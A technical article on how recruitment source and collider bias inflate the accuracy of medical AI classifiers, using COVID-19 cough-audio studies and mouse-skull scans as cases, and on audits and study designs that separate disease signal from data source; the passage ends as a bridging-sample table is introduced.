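During the pandemic, many researchers hoped phones could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 published papers supporting the idea by July 2022, 44 of which reported a score above 0.90. Some of the data had obvious problems. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, point out that one early study took its uninfected participants from countries with few infections, so its model may have learned to recognize which country people came from.

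The UK Health Security Agency collected a much larger data set to check such claims. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the collection, which ran from March 2021 to March 2022. Volunteers used a web page to record themselves reading a sentence, breathing out sharply three times, coughing once and coughing three times. The agency linked each person's recordings to their test result, nearly always from a PCR test, the standard laboratory method. After quality checks, 67,842 people remained, of whom 23,514 were infected.

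All the volunteers answered the same online survey, so their data has few of the differences in wording and format found in many mixed data sets. However, they came from two sources. REACT-1, a survey, posted invitations to a random sample of people on the health service's patient records in England and tested them whether or not they felt ill. NHS Test and Trace was the public testing service, which people used mainly because they had symptoms, had been near an infected person or had already tested positive at home.

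Random sampling finds few infected people, and the agency added the second route to get more. At first it concentrated on people whom Test and Trace had found to be positive, and over the year it sent them about 474,000 text messages. It did not begin regular invitations to people with negative results until September 2021. The outcome, in the records that Pigoli and colleagues analysed up to November 29, 2021, was close to complete nesting:

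| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

The recruitment route alone could have identified 98.8% of the infected and 96.0% of the uninfected, for an AUC of 0.97. Route and infection were even more closely linked in the training data, because Pigoli and colleagues put all 962 uninfected people from Test and Trace into the main test set, leaving none for training. They did this to find out whether recruitment was misleading the models. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (2026), which reuses these data, reports an AUC of 0.997 for the recruitment route alone in the training set. It adds that this does not prove that audio models exploit recruitment, since a model receives only the recording and would have to detect the route from something audible.

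### Selection on a common effect

Symptoms are the most likely audible clue. Coppock and colleagues explain why with a causal diagram of recruitment. In it, COVID-19 infection causes symptoms such as coughing. Infection also affects who enrols, because the agency preferred people with positive tests. Symptoms affect enrolment because people with symptoms went for tests. Age and gender affect enrolment too.

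Epidemiologists call a variable that two others affect a collider, and here the collider is enrolment. Selecting people based on a collider can cause a distortion called collider bias. Berkson described this bias among hospital patients, where the collider is admission. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* warns that it can also occur in samples of volunteers. The British participants had both taken a test and volunteered.

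Suppose 2,000 of a town's 100,000 people are infected, and 20% of people, infected or not, have a headache unrelated to the virus. A random survey enrols 1% of the town. A testing service then adds half of the infected people with headaches, who got tested because they felt ill, and 5% of the infected people without headaches.

| | People in the town | Chance of enrolment | People in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
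| Infected, headache | 400 | 51% | 204 |
| Infected, no headache | 1,600 | 6% | 96 |
| Not infected, headache | 19,600 | 1% | 196 |
| Not infected, no headache | 78,400 | 1% | 784 |

In the study, 68% of infected people have a headache, compared with 20% of uninfected people. Headache alone would detect the infection with an AUC of 0.74 in the study, although it has no predictive value in the town.

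The direction of the bias depends on how people enter the study. Here, enrolment favours people who have both the infection and the headache, so the two seem linked. If having either one is enough, each seems to make the other less likely. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* gives an example from early in the pandemic, when tests went mainly to severely ill patients and healthcare workers. Among the people tested, working in healthcare appeared to protect against severe COVID-19, because most of the others were tested because they were severely ill.

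COVID-19 causes symptoms, so selection in the British data exaggerated a real association. Coppock and colleagues compared three populations. The first was their actual volunteers. The second was a general population in which they assumed 2% were infected, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. The third was a set of volunteers they chose so that infected and uninfected people had the same symptoms.

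| | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | Correlation of infection and symptoms | AUC of symptoms, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 96% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| General population | 65% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Matched volunteers | 93% | 93% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The correlations exaggerate the effect of selection. A correlation between two yes-or-no variables shrinks when one of them is rare, and infection was much rarer in the general population (2%) than among the volunteers (35%). If 35% of the general population had been infected, with the same shares of infected and uninfected people having symptoms, the correlation would have been about 0.45. The remaining gap, from 0.45 to 0.66, comes from the stronger link between infection and symptoms among the volunteers. The AUC does not depend on how common infection is, so its fall from 0.85 to 0.73 is a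 fairer measure of the effect.

### From 0.846 to 0.619

Coppock and colleagues fixed their analysis plan in advance and tried three kinds of model. A neural network pretrained on more than two million other audio clips performed best. The table gives its AUC on several test sets, for the spoken sentence and for three coughs.

| Test set | Sentence | Three coughs |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 | 0.809 |
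| Places, languages and ethnic groups held out of training | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Volunteers who joined after November 29, 2021 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| Matched volunteers | 0.619 | 0.577 |
| Matched volunteers who joined after November 29, 2021 | 0.621 | 0.569 |

The second and third rows resemble the checks that careful developers usually make, and the model did fairly well on both. People from a new town, or from the following winter, had still mostly entered the study by the same two routes, with the same link between infection and symptoms. The AUC fell sharply only when the researchers removed that link.

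In the matched test, each infected person was paired with an uninfected person who had the same recruitment route, gender and ten-year age group. The two also had to match on cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, asthma, and whether they had any symptom at all. This produced 907 pairs. Since the data up to November contained only 164 infected people from REACT-1, at least 743 pairs must have come from Test and Trace. The matched test is therefore also a within-source evaluation, mostly of people who had gone to the same service with similar complaints.

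The spoken sentence worked better than the coughs in every row, which is surprising because cough is a well-known symptom of the disease. Speech also carries information about a person's age, accent and education, so Budd and colleagues expected it to be more prone to bias from these traits. Matching controlled for age but not for accent or education.

Training on matched volunteers did not help much. The AUC for the spoken sentence was 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the later one. The two people in a training pair did not have to be recruited by the same route. If the pairs came from the main training data, they could not have been, because that data contained no uninfected people from Test and Trace. A model could still have learned any remaining audible differences between the two routes.

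Pigoli and colleagues compared a logistic regression that used only background information about the volunteers, such as age and symptoms, with a simpler audio model. On a random split, the background information predicted infection better than the volunteers' voices did, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.80. On the matched test set, the two predicted infection about equally well, with AUCs of 0.59 for background information and 0.60 for audio.

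After matching, predictions from the background information still scored above chance (0.50), presumably because the pairs could still differ in unmatched symptoms, such as fever or loss of smell. The audio model may have used similar differences, for instance if people with a fever sound tired. Its score of 0.60 therefore doesn't prove that infection affects the voice apart from its symptoms.

Most participants also knew their test result when they made the recordings. Budd and colleagues note that this could affect participants' emotions, behaviour and choice of where to record. Someone who has just tested positive may be anxious, or alone in a bedroom with different acoustics, and the survey answers would not show it.

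To look for such hidden differences, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording in the simpler model's feature data with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.50 expected by chance. They took the remaining 0.05 as a sign of hidden confounding, because none of the recordings now came from an infected person. But it could still reflect COVID-19's effect on the voice, because hoarseness caused by COVID-19 may closely resemble hoarseness caused by a cold, and the replacement would preserve it. Coppock and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

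### What matched accuracy measures

Matching on cough removes the bias that recruitment added, but it also removes useful information, because COVID-19 does cause coughing. The drop from 0.846 to 0.619 is therefore not entirely due to bias, and 0.619 is not a reliable measure of the audio model's true accuracy.

A device that detected symptoms perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.85 among the volunteers, 0.73 in the general population and 0.50 after matching. The 0.73 would be its value as a screening test, but anyone relying on the matched result would wrongly conclude that it had none. Matched accuracy measures only how well the recording separates infected from uninfected people with the same recorded symptoms, age, gender and recruitment route. That is useful to a health service that can ask about symptoms, but it is the wrong measure for someone who needs to monitor people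 who can't or won't answer.

To estimate the value in the general population, the researchers selected volunteers from their test data to resemble that population. In this selection, 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms. There were equal numbers of men and women, and the ages were the same in both groups.

| Information used | AUC in the simulated general population | 95% confidence interval |
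|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.733 | 0.717 to 0.748 |
| Symptoms and background | 0.757 | 0.743 to 0.771 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.772 to 0.801 |

By this estimate, about half of the fall from 0.846 to 0.619 comes from making the mix of symptoms and ages realistic, and the other half from matching, which removes symptoms as a clue. The split is approximate because the models behind the first two figures were trained on different parts of the data. It still suggests that counting the whole 0.227 as lost accuracy overstates the effect of recruitment by about a factor of two.

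Audio alone did about as well as the single question of whether a person has any symptoms, with an AUC of 0.73. This would be expected if the network mostly detected symptoms, though two methods with the same AUC can flag different people. Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787, so the two methods evidently did differ somewhat. The gain is too large to be chance, but it may overstate what audio adds. The simulated population had a realistic mix of symptoms but was not matched on recruitment route, so any audible difference between Test and Trace users and REACT-1 participants would make audio look more accurate.

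Coppock and colleagues found a similar ranking in another research group's data set. In a simulated general population, predictions from symptoms had an AUC of 0.79 and predictions from audio had an AUC of 0.68. The test set was small, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

Whether a gain of 0.03 is worth having depends on the use. The researchers measured benefit in infections prevented per person tested. In the simplest version, where a missed infection does no extra harm, the formula is:

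benefit = π × sensitivity × (R − ε) − (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × ε

Here π is the share of people infected, R is the number of others whom an infected person would infect, and ε is the burden of isolating one person, expressed in infections. The single question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. If π is 2%, R is 1 and ε is 0.02, screening 1,000 people has a net benefit equal to preventing about 9 infections. If ε is 0.2 instead, there is a net loss equal to about 29 infections, because 196 healthy people would have to stay at home. When the researchers compared symptoms alone with symptoms plus audio in this way, neither was better for all values of π, R and ε.

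### Audio studies since 2025

Researchers still use the British recordings. *RespiraMFM* (2026), which presents a general model for respiratory diseases, includes them alongside the Indian Coswara collection and charts symptoms by test result in both. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* evaluates its models on matched test sets from four collections, including these two and one on tuberculosis. It matched the Coswara test set before running any model.

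Matching controls to cases by age and gender can leave the main source of selection bias in place. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection* (2025) used COUGHVID, a collection of coughs that people recorded online. Its cases and controls had the same mix of ages and genders, with 1,080 recordings in each group. But all the controls were people labelled healthy, which excluded anyone who had symptoms without COVID-19. A cough test would most need to tell those people apart from the infected, and with them excluded, a model that only detected illness could still perform well.

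## Tests that show whether a model is using the source

Schuler and Schuler used their mouse-skull scans to compare a neural network with a rule based on each mouse's study. They also built an audit of six checks, which needs only a record of where each scan came from and the predictions that developers usually save. They acknowledge that none of the checks is new, but the order matters because an auditor first finds out whether the data can reveal a problem.

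### Six checks on mouse skulls

Four of the 23 studies in the collection surveyed natural variation between strains and supplied only controls. Those four account for 78% of all controls. Some of the other studies supplied only mutants, and the rest supplied both. One network separated mutants from controls. A second network was given only mutants and classified them by mutated gene, using 16 gene labels.

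| Check | What the auditor computes | Result for the mouse skulls | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-by-source table | Number of records with each label in each source | Each gene label came from a single study | Whether the model uses the link |
| Provenance-only baseline | Accuracy of a model that sees provenance but no scans | Mutant or control: 0.874, against 0.872 for the network. Gene: 0.720, against 0.848 | How much of the network's accuracy comes from provenance |
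| Within-source evaluation | Accuracy among records from the same source | AUC of 0.59, 0.77 and 0.85 in the three studies with more than five test controls | Whether the remaining accuracy reflects the mutation or unrecorded differences within a study |
| Concentration within a source | Share of the predicted probability that falls on labels from the record's own source | 98.8% | Whether the network recognizes studies, since a perfect gene classifier would reach 100% |
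| Error patterns | Number of errors that pick another label from the same source and background | 18 of 20, against about 2 if errors were random | Whether the network confused similar skulls or similar provenance |
| Consistency across partitions | Whether the same confusions appear in the validation and test data | Several reversed direction | Whether a consistent pattern would appear in data from new sources |

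The network's errors on controls were the clearest sign of trouble. It wrongly classified as mutants 7 of the 158 test controls (4%) from studies that supplied only controls, but 36 of the 53 (68%) from studies that also supplied mutants. For most of the 36, it put the probability of a mutation above 0.99, so a different threshold would not have helped. It had apparently learned features that mutants share with controls from the same study, such as those of a common laboratory strain.

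The AUC was 0.927 on the whole test set, but 0.729 on the 216 mice from the nine studies that had both mutants and controls in the test data. It was 0.992 on the other mice, which came from studies with only mutants or only controls, so the study alone determines the label. The test set contained 211 mutants and 211 controls, which makes 44,521 mutant-control pairs. In only 8,639 pairs (19%) did both mice come from the nine mixed studies, so the AUC of 0.927 mostly measured easier comparisons. Even 0.729 is not a within-source figure, because most of those 8,639 pairs still compare mice from two different studies.

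Six of the gene classifier's 20 errors confused three closely related genes. A network that had learned skull shape might make these errors, but so would one that recognized only the study and strain, because a single study had bred all three mutations on the same strains. Similarly, a diagnostic model might confuse two lung diseases because the diseases are similar, or because both sets of patients came from the same chest clinic.

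To test whether the network used anything besides study, strain, life stage and sex, Schuler and Schuler retrained it on 924 mice, selected so that these four variables could no longer predict the label. Its AUC averaged 0.77 to 0.79 within groups of comparable mice, and 0.63 to 0.65 on studies held out of training. The network had evidently found some real difference between mutants and controls, but it may be a difference in scanning, because the collection does not record which of three scanners produced each image.

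The hypothetical clinic's audit would end within a few minutes. Its label-by-source table has 300 cases and no controls under "hospital", and the reverse under "online". A baseline that predicts the label from the source alone has an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.889 for the model. Because each source has only one label, the team can't evaluate the model within a source. Every error also gives a person the other source's label, so the checks on concentration and error patterns only restate the model's accuracy. The team can't tell from these data whether the model is using the source, so it needs other tests.

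### Features the disease cannot cause

One test needs no new participants. The team lists features that the disease could not plausibly affect, called negative-control features, then trains a simple model on those alone and measures how well it predicts the label in held-out records. An AUC well above 0.5 means that cases and controls differ in something other than the disease.

Illness may change body weight, but it should not affect whether the recorded number is a multiple of five. Suppose nurses weigh patients to the nearest kilogram, so 20% of hospital weights are multiples of five, while online respondents often round and 60% of theirs are. This feature alone would distinguish patients from controls with an AUC of 0.70, because the AUC for a yes-or-no feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two shares. A flexible model that receives body weight could learn this pattern without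 a separate feature for rounding.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) applied the idea to a public collection of brain scans in which the tumour-free images came from a different source than the tumour images. A model given only information from the file headers, and nothing about anatomy, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would give 0.5.

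The result also depends on the test data. In a collection of chest X-rays, the same kind of model reached 0.992 in cross-validation on the training images but 0.496 on the official test images. The link between headers and labels was strong in the training data and absent from the test data. Under complete nesting, a random split would preserve the link in both the training and test data.

A dataset that passes one of these tests may still fail another. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) examined part of the Chinese mammography archive that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues had used as a source of abnormal images. Image dimensions and texture barely predicted the diagnosis, if at all, with scores of 0.50 and 0.58. The order of the records predicted it almost perfectly, because the label file listed long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. The researchers added the check on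 record order only after they had seen other results. An archive of digitized films passed the test on record order but failed the one on image geometry.

Record order and form version can mislead a diagnostic model only if some trace of them reaches the model. In the clinic's data, form version would predict the label perfectly, but only because the data are completely nested. Rounding, blank fields and unused answer options are more informative because they remain in the features.

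Interpreting missing values requires medical judgment, however. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) found that the pattern of missing values alone helped predict kidney disease in a widely used dataset. Doctors order more tests for patients who seem ill, so the disease itself may explain some of that pattern. Deleting the incomplete records removed most of the data, reversed the balance of cases and controls, and produced deceptively strong cross-validation results.

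### Telling the sources apart among people with the same label

In another test, the team trains a classifier to predict which source each record came from, using the features the diagnostic model receives. The people from both sources must have the same label, because if all the hospital records belonged to cases, the classifier could identify the source by detecting the disease.

The clinic's team would therefore need some hospital patients without the disorder to compare with its online controls. In the example with symptom A and the blank field, the classifier would reach an AUC of 0.85 entirely because of the blank field, since the symptom is equally common in the two groups.

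In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues turned this into a general audit. They calculate the utility and detectability of every recorded attribute, such as age, hospital or camera. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the data. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

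In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year and the original image size had the highest combined detectability and utility, even though the researchers had resized all the images before the audit. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had no utility. Age had some utility, but a network could hardly detect it. In a table of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values.

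Drenkow and colleagues train separate attribute models within each label when the disease produces the features, as it does with symptoms. They do not hold the label fixed when the features help cause the outcome, as in predicting death, because selecting only patients who died would create collider bias. They warn that an expert still has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a flaw in the data or a legitimate sign of disease.

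A laboratory version of the test holds the biology fixed. Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, photographed cells on plates with 96 small wells and set some wells aside as controls. A simple classifier given only images of the control wells predicted the experimental batch, the plate and the position on the plate better than chance.

Classifiers can often tell sources apart, so a high score from one is only a warning. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a network could tell four large X-ray collections apart almost perfectly from the pixels. The source classifier that Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained on mammograms was just as successful. Disease cannot explain its success, because the diagnostic model built on the same image features was much less accurate. Neither result measures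 how much a diagnostic model relies on differences between sources.

How well the source can be predicted depends on the classifier. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) predicted the medical centre of a tissue image from the three most similar images. This simple method measures how prominent the centre is in a model's features, whereas a powerful classifier may find traces that the diagnostic model never uses. A team can also freeze its trained diagnostic network and replace only the last layer with one that predicts the source. If the new layer succeeds, the network has kept information about the source, though that information may have little effect on the diagnosis.

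### Scoring hospital patients without the disorder

The most direct test runs the finished model on people for whom source and disease point in different directions. The clinic's team collects the files of 100 hospital patients whom doctors have examined and found not to have the disorder. It converts these files exactly as it converted the others, keeps the threshold at 0.5 and counts how many patients the model flags. It does the same with 100 new online controls. The blank-field model should give the following result:

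| Group | Flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hospital patients without the disorder | 80 | 70.8% to 87.3% |
| 100 new online controls | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |

These exact binomial intervals, the kind that Schuler and Schuler used for the mouse controls, are so far apart that a much smaller test would have been enough. With only ten hospital patients, the team should expect about eight false positives. The interval for eight out of ten runs from 44% to 97%, which excludes the 10% false positive rate implied by a specificity of 90%, so ten files could be enough to refute a published specificity that high.

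Showing that the model has a low false-positive rate requires testing more people. If it flagged one of ten hospital patients without the condition, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%. If it flagged 10 of 100, the rate could be at most about 18%, which would be fairly good evidence that the model's specificity holds in this hospital.

The team can also use the 100 patients for a within-source evaluation, by comparing their scores with those of the 60 hospital cases it kept out of training. The AUC should be about 0.60, with an interval from roughly 0.51 to 0.69, instead of 0.889.

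A high false-positive rate can have more than one cause. A model that relied on pain, as in the earlier example of the spectrum effect, would also flag 80 of these patients, because they are ill. The team could distinguish the two explanations by asking the same 100 patients to fill in the online form. The number of false positives should fall to about 10 if the model relies on blank fields, but stay near 80 if it relies on pain. The model would not work at the clinic in either case, but the two problems need different remedies.

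Orthopaedic patients may have different paperwork and complaints from people whom doctors would refer to this clinic, so the result for one group may not hold for the other. A few of the supposed false positives may have the disorder, though that could hardly explain 80 of them.

A 2019 experiment with cells shows how little evidence a study may contain about whether a model is using the source. Venugopalan and colleagues tried to recognize spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, from images of skin cells. They grew cells from 12 patients and 15 healthy people of similar age, race and sex, and took about two million images. In each of 12 rounds of cross-validation, they held out the cells of one patient and one healthy person and trained a network on the rest.

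The network did better than chance in 11 rounds and worse than chance in one. That one was the only round in which both people's cells came from the same laboratory. In the other rounds, the network could have used the difference between laboratories as a clue.

The result is suggestive but weak, because only one pair of people could test the alternative explanation, despite the two million images. If the one failure had fallen on a random round, there would have been a 1 in 12 chance of it falling on the same-laboratory pair. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that the cells in that round may have been unusual.

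### Shuffling labels within a source

Permutation tests measure what a model can learn after researchers deliberately break the link between features and disease. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues developed a version for known confounders. Their data came from a Parkinson's disease study that used phone sensors to record people walking for 30 seconds. The people with Parkinson's were usually older than the controls, and age also changes how people walk.

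The researchers divided participants into six groups by sex and age. Within each group, they randomly shuffled the labels among participants, which kept each group's number of cases the same. They trained a model on the shuffled labels, tested it on other shuffled labels and recorded the AUC. If the model cannot learn anything from age and sex, the average AUC over many repetitions should be 0.5.

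With shuffled labels, the models' average AUC was about 0.7. With the true labels, their AUCs were above 0.81, but the researchers estimated that these would fall to about 0.66 without confounding. When they used a subset of participants matched for age and sex, the average with shuffled labels fell to 0.5, so matching had worked. A statistical weighting method reduced the confounding but did not remove it.

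The estimate of 0.66 has not held up well. The following year, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues corrected their own method in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), because it misjudges the role of the confounder whenever the features also contain a real sign of disease. Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu demonstrated the same flaw in simulations in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019).

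Suppose 95 of 100 older people have the disease and 5 of 100 younger people do. After the labels are shuffled within each age group, about 181 of the 200 people still have their true label, because most people in each group share the same one. A model that ignored age and recognized only the disease would still score well on the shuffled labels, so the test would wrongly suggest that the model relied on age.

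In a linear model with standardized variables, let *d* be the effect of the disease on a feature, *c* the effect of the confounder on it, and *r* the correlation between confounder and disease. The association between the feature and the label is then:

before shuffling: *d* + *c* × *r*

average after shuffling: *d* × *r*² + *c* × *r*

Shuffling the labels should leave only *c* × *r*. In the example with two age groups, *r* is 0.9, so 81% of the disease's real effect remains.

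When nesting is complete, *r* equals 1 and both lines become *d* + *c*. Shuffling labels among the 300 hospital records changes nothing, because all 300 are labelled "case". Every repetition would give the clinic model's AUC of 0.889, whether the model relied on the source, the disease or both. The formula for the unconfounded AUC would divide zero by zero.

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) proposes two tests that need only a model's predictions, without retraining. The partial confounder test keeps the labels and scores fixed and reassigns the confounder, in the simplest case by shuffling the source among people with the same label. If the scores are more strongly associated with the true source than with nearly all the reassigned ones, they contain information about the source that the label doesn't explain. The full confounder test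 checks whether the confounder could explain all of the model's accuracy.

Spisak applied the partial and full tests to a model that recognized autism in brain scans from many centres with an AUC of 0.71. The centre explained only 2% of the variation in diagnosis but 17% of the variation in the model's predictions. The partial test showed that the predictions clearly depended on the centre, and the full test showed that the centre did not fully explain them. Two standard corrections reduced the 17% to 4% and 5%, but the partial test still detected some dependence (p = 0.04 and p = 0.009). When Spisak used one of these corrections to remove the effect of head movement, the share of variation in predictions explained by head movement rose from 11% to 36%.

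A positive partial test does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because a good model may give hospital cases higher scores if they are sicker than online cases. The test also needs overlap. If everyone with the disease comes from the hospital, shuffling the source among them has no effect.

### The Confounding Index

The result of a permutation test depends on how strongly source and label are linked in the data set. Ferrari and colleagues designed their Confounding Index to avoid this dependence. They train the same kind of classifier repeatedly while strengthening the link between confounder and label in steps.

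With hospital and online records, each training set would contain *N*(1 + *b*) hospital cases, *N*(1 − *b*) online cases, *N*(1 − *b*) hospital controls and *N*(1 + *b*) online controls. At *b* = 0, the four groups are equal in size. At *b* = 1, the data are completely nested. The researchers test each model on a favourable set, made up of hospital cases and online controls, and on an unfavourable set of online cases and hospital controls. They then average the gap between the two AUCs over all values of *b*:

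Φ = ∫₀¹ [AUC(favourable) − AUC(unfavourable)] d*b*

They repeat this with the link reversed, so that most training cases come from the online source, and take the larger of the two results as the index. A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means the largest possible effect. The index is valid only if the favourable AUC rises steadily with *b* and the unfavourable AUC falls.

With unlimited data, the symptom would count for more than the clinic's other feature, the blank field, up to a *b* of about 0.43. The two AUCs would then be 0.81 and 0.49, a gap of 0.32. Above that *b*, the blank field would count for more, and the AUCs would be 0.89 and 0.19, a gap of 0.70. The average gap is 0.43 × 0.32 + 0.57 × 0.70, or 0.54.

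Ferrari and colleagues calculated the index for a classifier that distinguished people with autism from healthy controls by 296 measurements of the brain.

| Possible confounder | Confounding Index |
|---|---|
| Age difference of about 11 years | Over 0.6 |
| Scanning site | 0.54 |
| Sex | 0.43 |
| Handedness | 0.01 |

They conclude that studies limited to right-handed people may have turned away participants unnecessarily, at least with this classifier and these measurements. The site result also shows why source prediction alone can be too alarming. The same type of classifier could tell two scanning sites apart with an AUC of 0.99, even among matched participants, but the index for site was only a little over half its maximum.

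The index describes how easily a source could mislead a classifier, but not how much of an existing model's accuracy came from the source. Calculating it also requires participants from all four groups, matched on other confounders. For sex, these requirements left about 150 of the 2,226 people in a collection. The clinic's team has only two of the four groups, so it could only train the model for *b* = 1 and run the favourable test, which is the study it has already done.

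### What feature attribution can add

Feature-attribution methods assign each feature a share of a model's score. They can help find clues that nobody thought to test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such methods have repeatedly exposed hidden failures in models with high accuracy. Some methods group the attributions for many records, which can reveal that a model uses different strategies for different patients.

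In a second project, Venugopalan and colleagues inspected their models and found an unwanted clue, the density of the cells. They had trained a network to distinguish nerve cells with a mutation linked to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, from cells without it. They also built a simpler model from 63 measurements of each image, such as brightness. Plots of how the simpler model's predictions changed with each measurement suggested that density was the clue. Attribution maps of the network fitted this explanation, because they highlighted empty parts of the images when the network correctly recognized cells without the mutation. A model that used only density did about as well as the network.

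A team can also edit a record and check whether the score changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. In the clinic example, deleting the occupation from an online control's form raises the predicted probability of disease from 11% to 82% if the person does not have symptom A, and from 31% to 94% if they do. This shows that the model uses the blank field. The test needs no new participants, but it works less well when the source slightly affects dozens of answers, since editing any one of them hardly changes the score.

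Attribution can also make a harmless feature look suspicious. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular methods give importance to variables that have no association with the label. Suppose a disorder raises the pulse, and so does coffee, which is unrelated to the disorder. A good model will subtract the effect of coffee from the pulse, so coffee will appear important. *cc-Shapley* (2026) traces such results to collider bias and argues that measuring importance properly requires knowing what causes what. If each source contained both cases and controls, a model could likewise use the form version legitimately, to correct for differences between two forms.

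Neither a model's accuracy nor even a perfect account of what it uses shows why a feature goes with the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy compares a model's predictions with outcomes, and an explanation describes only the model. An attribution method shows the same reliance on a blank field whether the field is blank because people are ill or because a hospital clerk skipped it.

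Their example is whether patients lie or stand for an X-ray. If sick people always took one position and healthy people the other, a model that recognized the position would make the same predictions as one that recognized the disease. Testing the models on more patients who fit this pattern would not distinguish them, but testing them on a single sick patient in the healthy position could. Oh and Jin add that such a patient will never turn up by chance if position and disease always go together, so researchers have to alter an image or find a setting where the two don't always go together. For the clinic, a bridging sample would supply the records needed to distinguish the models.

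## Study designs that separate disease from source

The hypothetical clinic's team would get the most reliable answer from a new study in which everyone comes from one source. The next best option is to recruit people from the missing groups, such as hospital patients without the disorder. Statistical corrections to the existing 600 records are the weakest remedy, because they cannot supply information about people the team never recruited.

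### One route into the study

In the best design, the clinic asks every patient newly referred during a set period to fill in the same form before seeing a specialist. The specialists then examine everyone the same way and diagnose them without seeing the model's scores. This single-gate design prevents both confounding by source and the spectrum effect.

The drawback of this design is that it needs many participants when the disease is rare. Holtman, Berger and colleagues, in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, give the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic gut symptoms. A study of 6,146 such children would include only about 61 with the disease, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a confidence interval of 70% to 90%.

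Holtman and colleagues describe six designs that reduce the work. One is the nested case-control design, which Biesheuvel and colleagues tested on patients with suspected blood clots. They used all 289 patients who had a clot but as few as 289 of the 1,006 who did not, and counted each sampled patient without a clot 3.48 times to restore the original proportions. Among patients with an abnormal result on D-dimer, a blood test for clots, 30% had a clot in both the full group and the typical sample.

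The clinic's team might be able to do the same with its archive. The team would list everyone referred in recent years, take the 300 patients with the disorder and a random 300 without it, and code only the notes that doctors wrote before the diagnosis. The team would not need an online survey. This would work only if the hospital gave both groups the same diagnostic examination and kept comparable files on them.

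Another of the six, the two-phase design, reduces the number of people doctors must examine. Everyone fills in the form, but doctors fully examine only the people the model flags and a random sample of those it clears. If 10% of 1,000 people have the disorder and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it flags 170 people and clears 830. Examining the 170 and a fifth of the others takes 336 examinations instead of 1,000. The estimate of sensitivity depends on very few people, because the random fifth should contain about four of the 20 cases the model missed. If it contained two, the estimated sensitivity would be 89%, and if it contained six, 73%. The design suits family practice better than a specialist clinic, where doctors examine every patient anyway.

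Archive cases can still help a team find out early that a test is poor. In *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025) propose recruiting from the target population from the start and, for one interim analysis, adding enough archive cases to make the numbers of cases and controls equal. The team stops the study if the interim sensitivity or specificity is below a limit set in advance. If the study continues, the final analysis excludes the archive cases.

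Suppose the clinic plans to recruit 500 patients and looks at the results after 100. About 10 will have the disorder and 90 will not, so the team borrows 80 cases to match the number of controls. The model that relied on a blank occupation field would correctly classify only about 18 of the 90 controls, a specificity of 20%, and the team would stop the study 400 patients early. The borrowed cases cannot raise specificity, because all the controls are the clinic's own patients. They can raise sensitivity, so the design does not allow a team to stop early and declare success.

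A Danish team used this design for a questionnaire on lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. The team recruited patients arriving at a spine clinic and added patients already waiting for surgery. After 107 cases and 138 controls, specificity was below the 68% limit and the study stopped.

Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues think the design could also have exposed weak rapid tests for COVID-19 sooner. Most of the tests examined in Germany met the official minimum sensitivity of 80% in studies that compared severely ill patients with people who had given blood before the pandemic. In later studies that recruited from the target population, sensitivity averaged 73% in people with symptoms and 55% in people without them.

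### Filling the missing groups

A team that cannot start again can add a bridging sample. Suppose the clinic's team codes the files of 100 referred patients whom specialists examined and found not to have the disorder. The table gives the odds ratios for the two features in the earlier example, with 95% confidence intervals. An odds ratio of 1 means that a feature is unrelated to which group a person is in.

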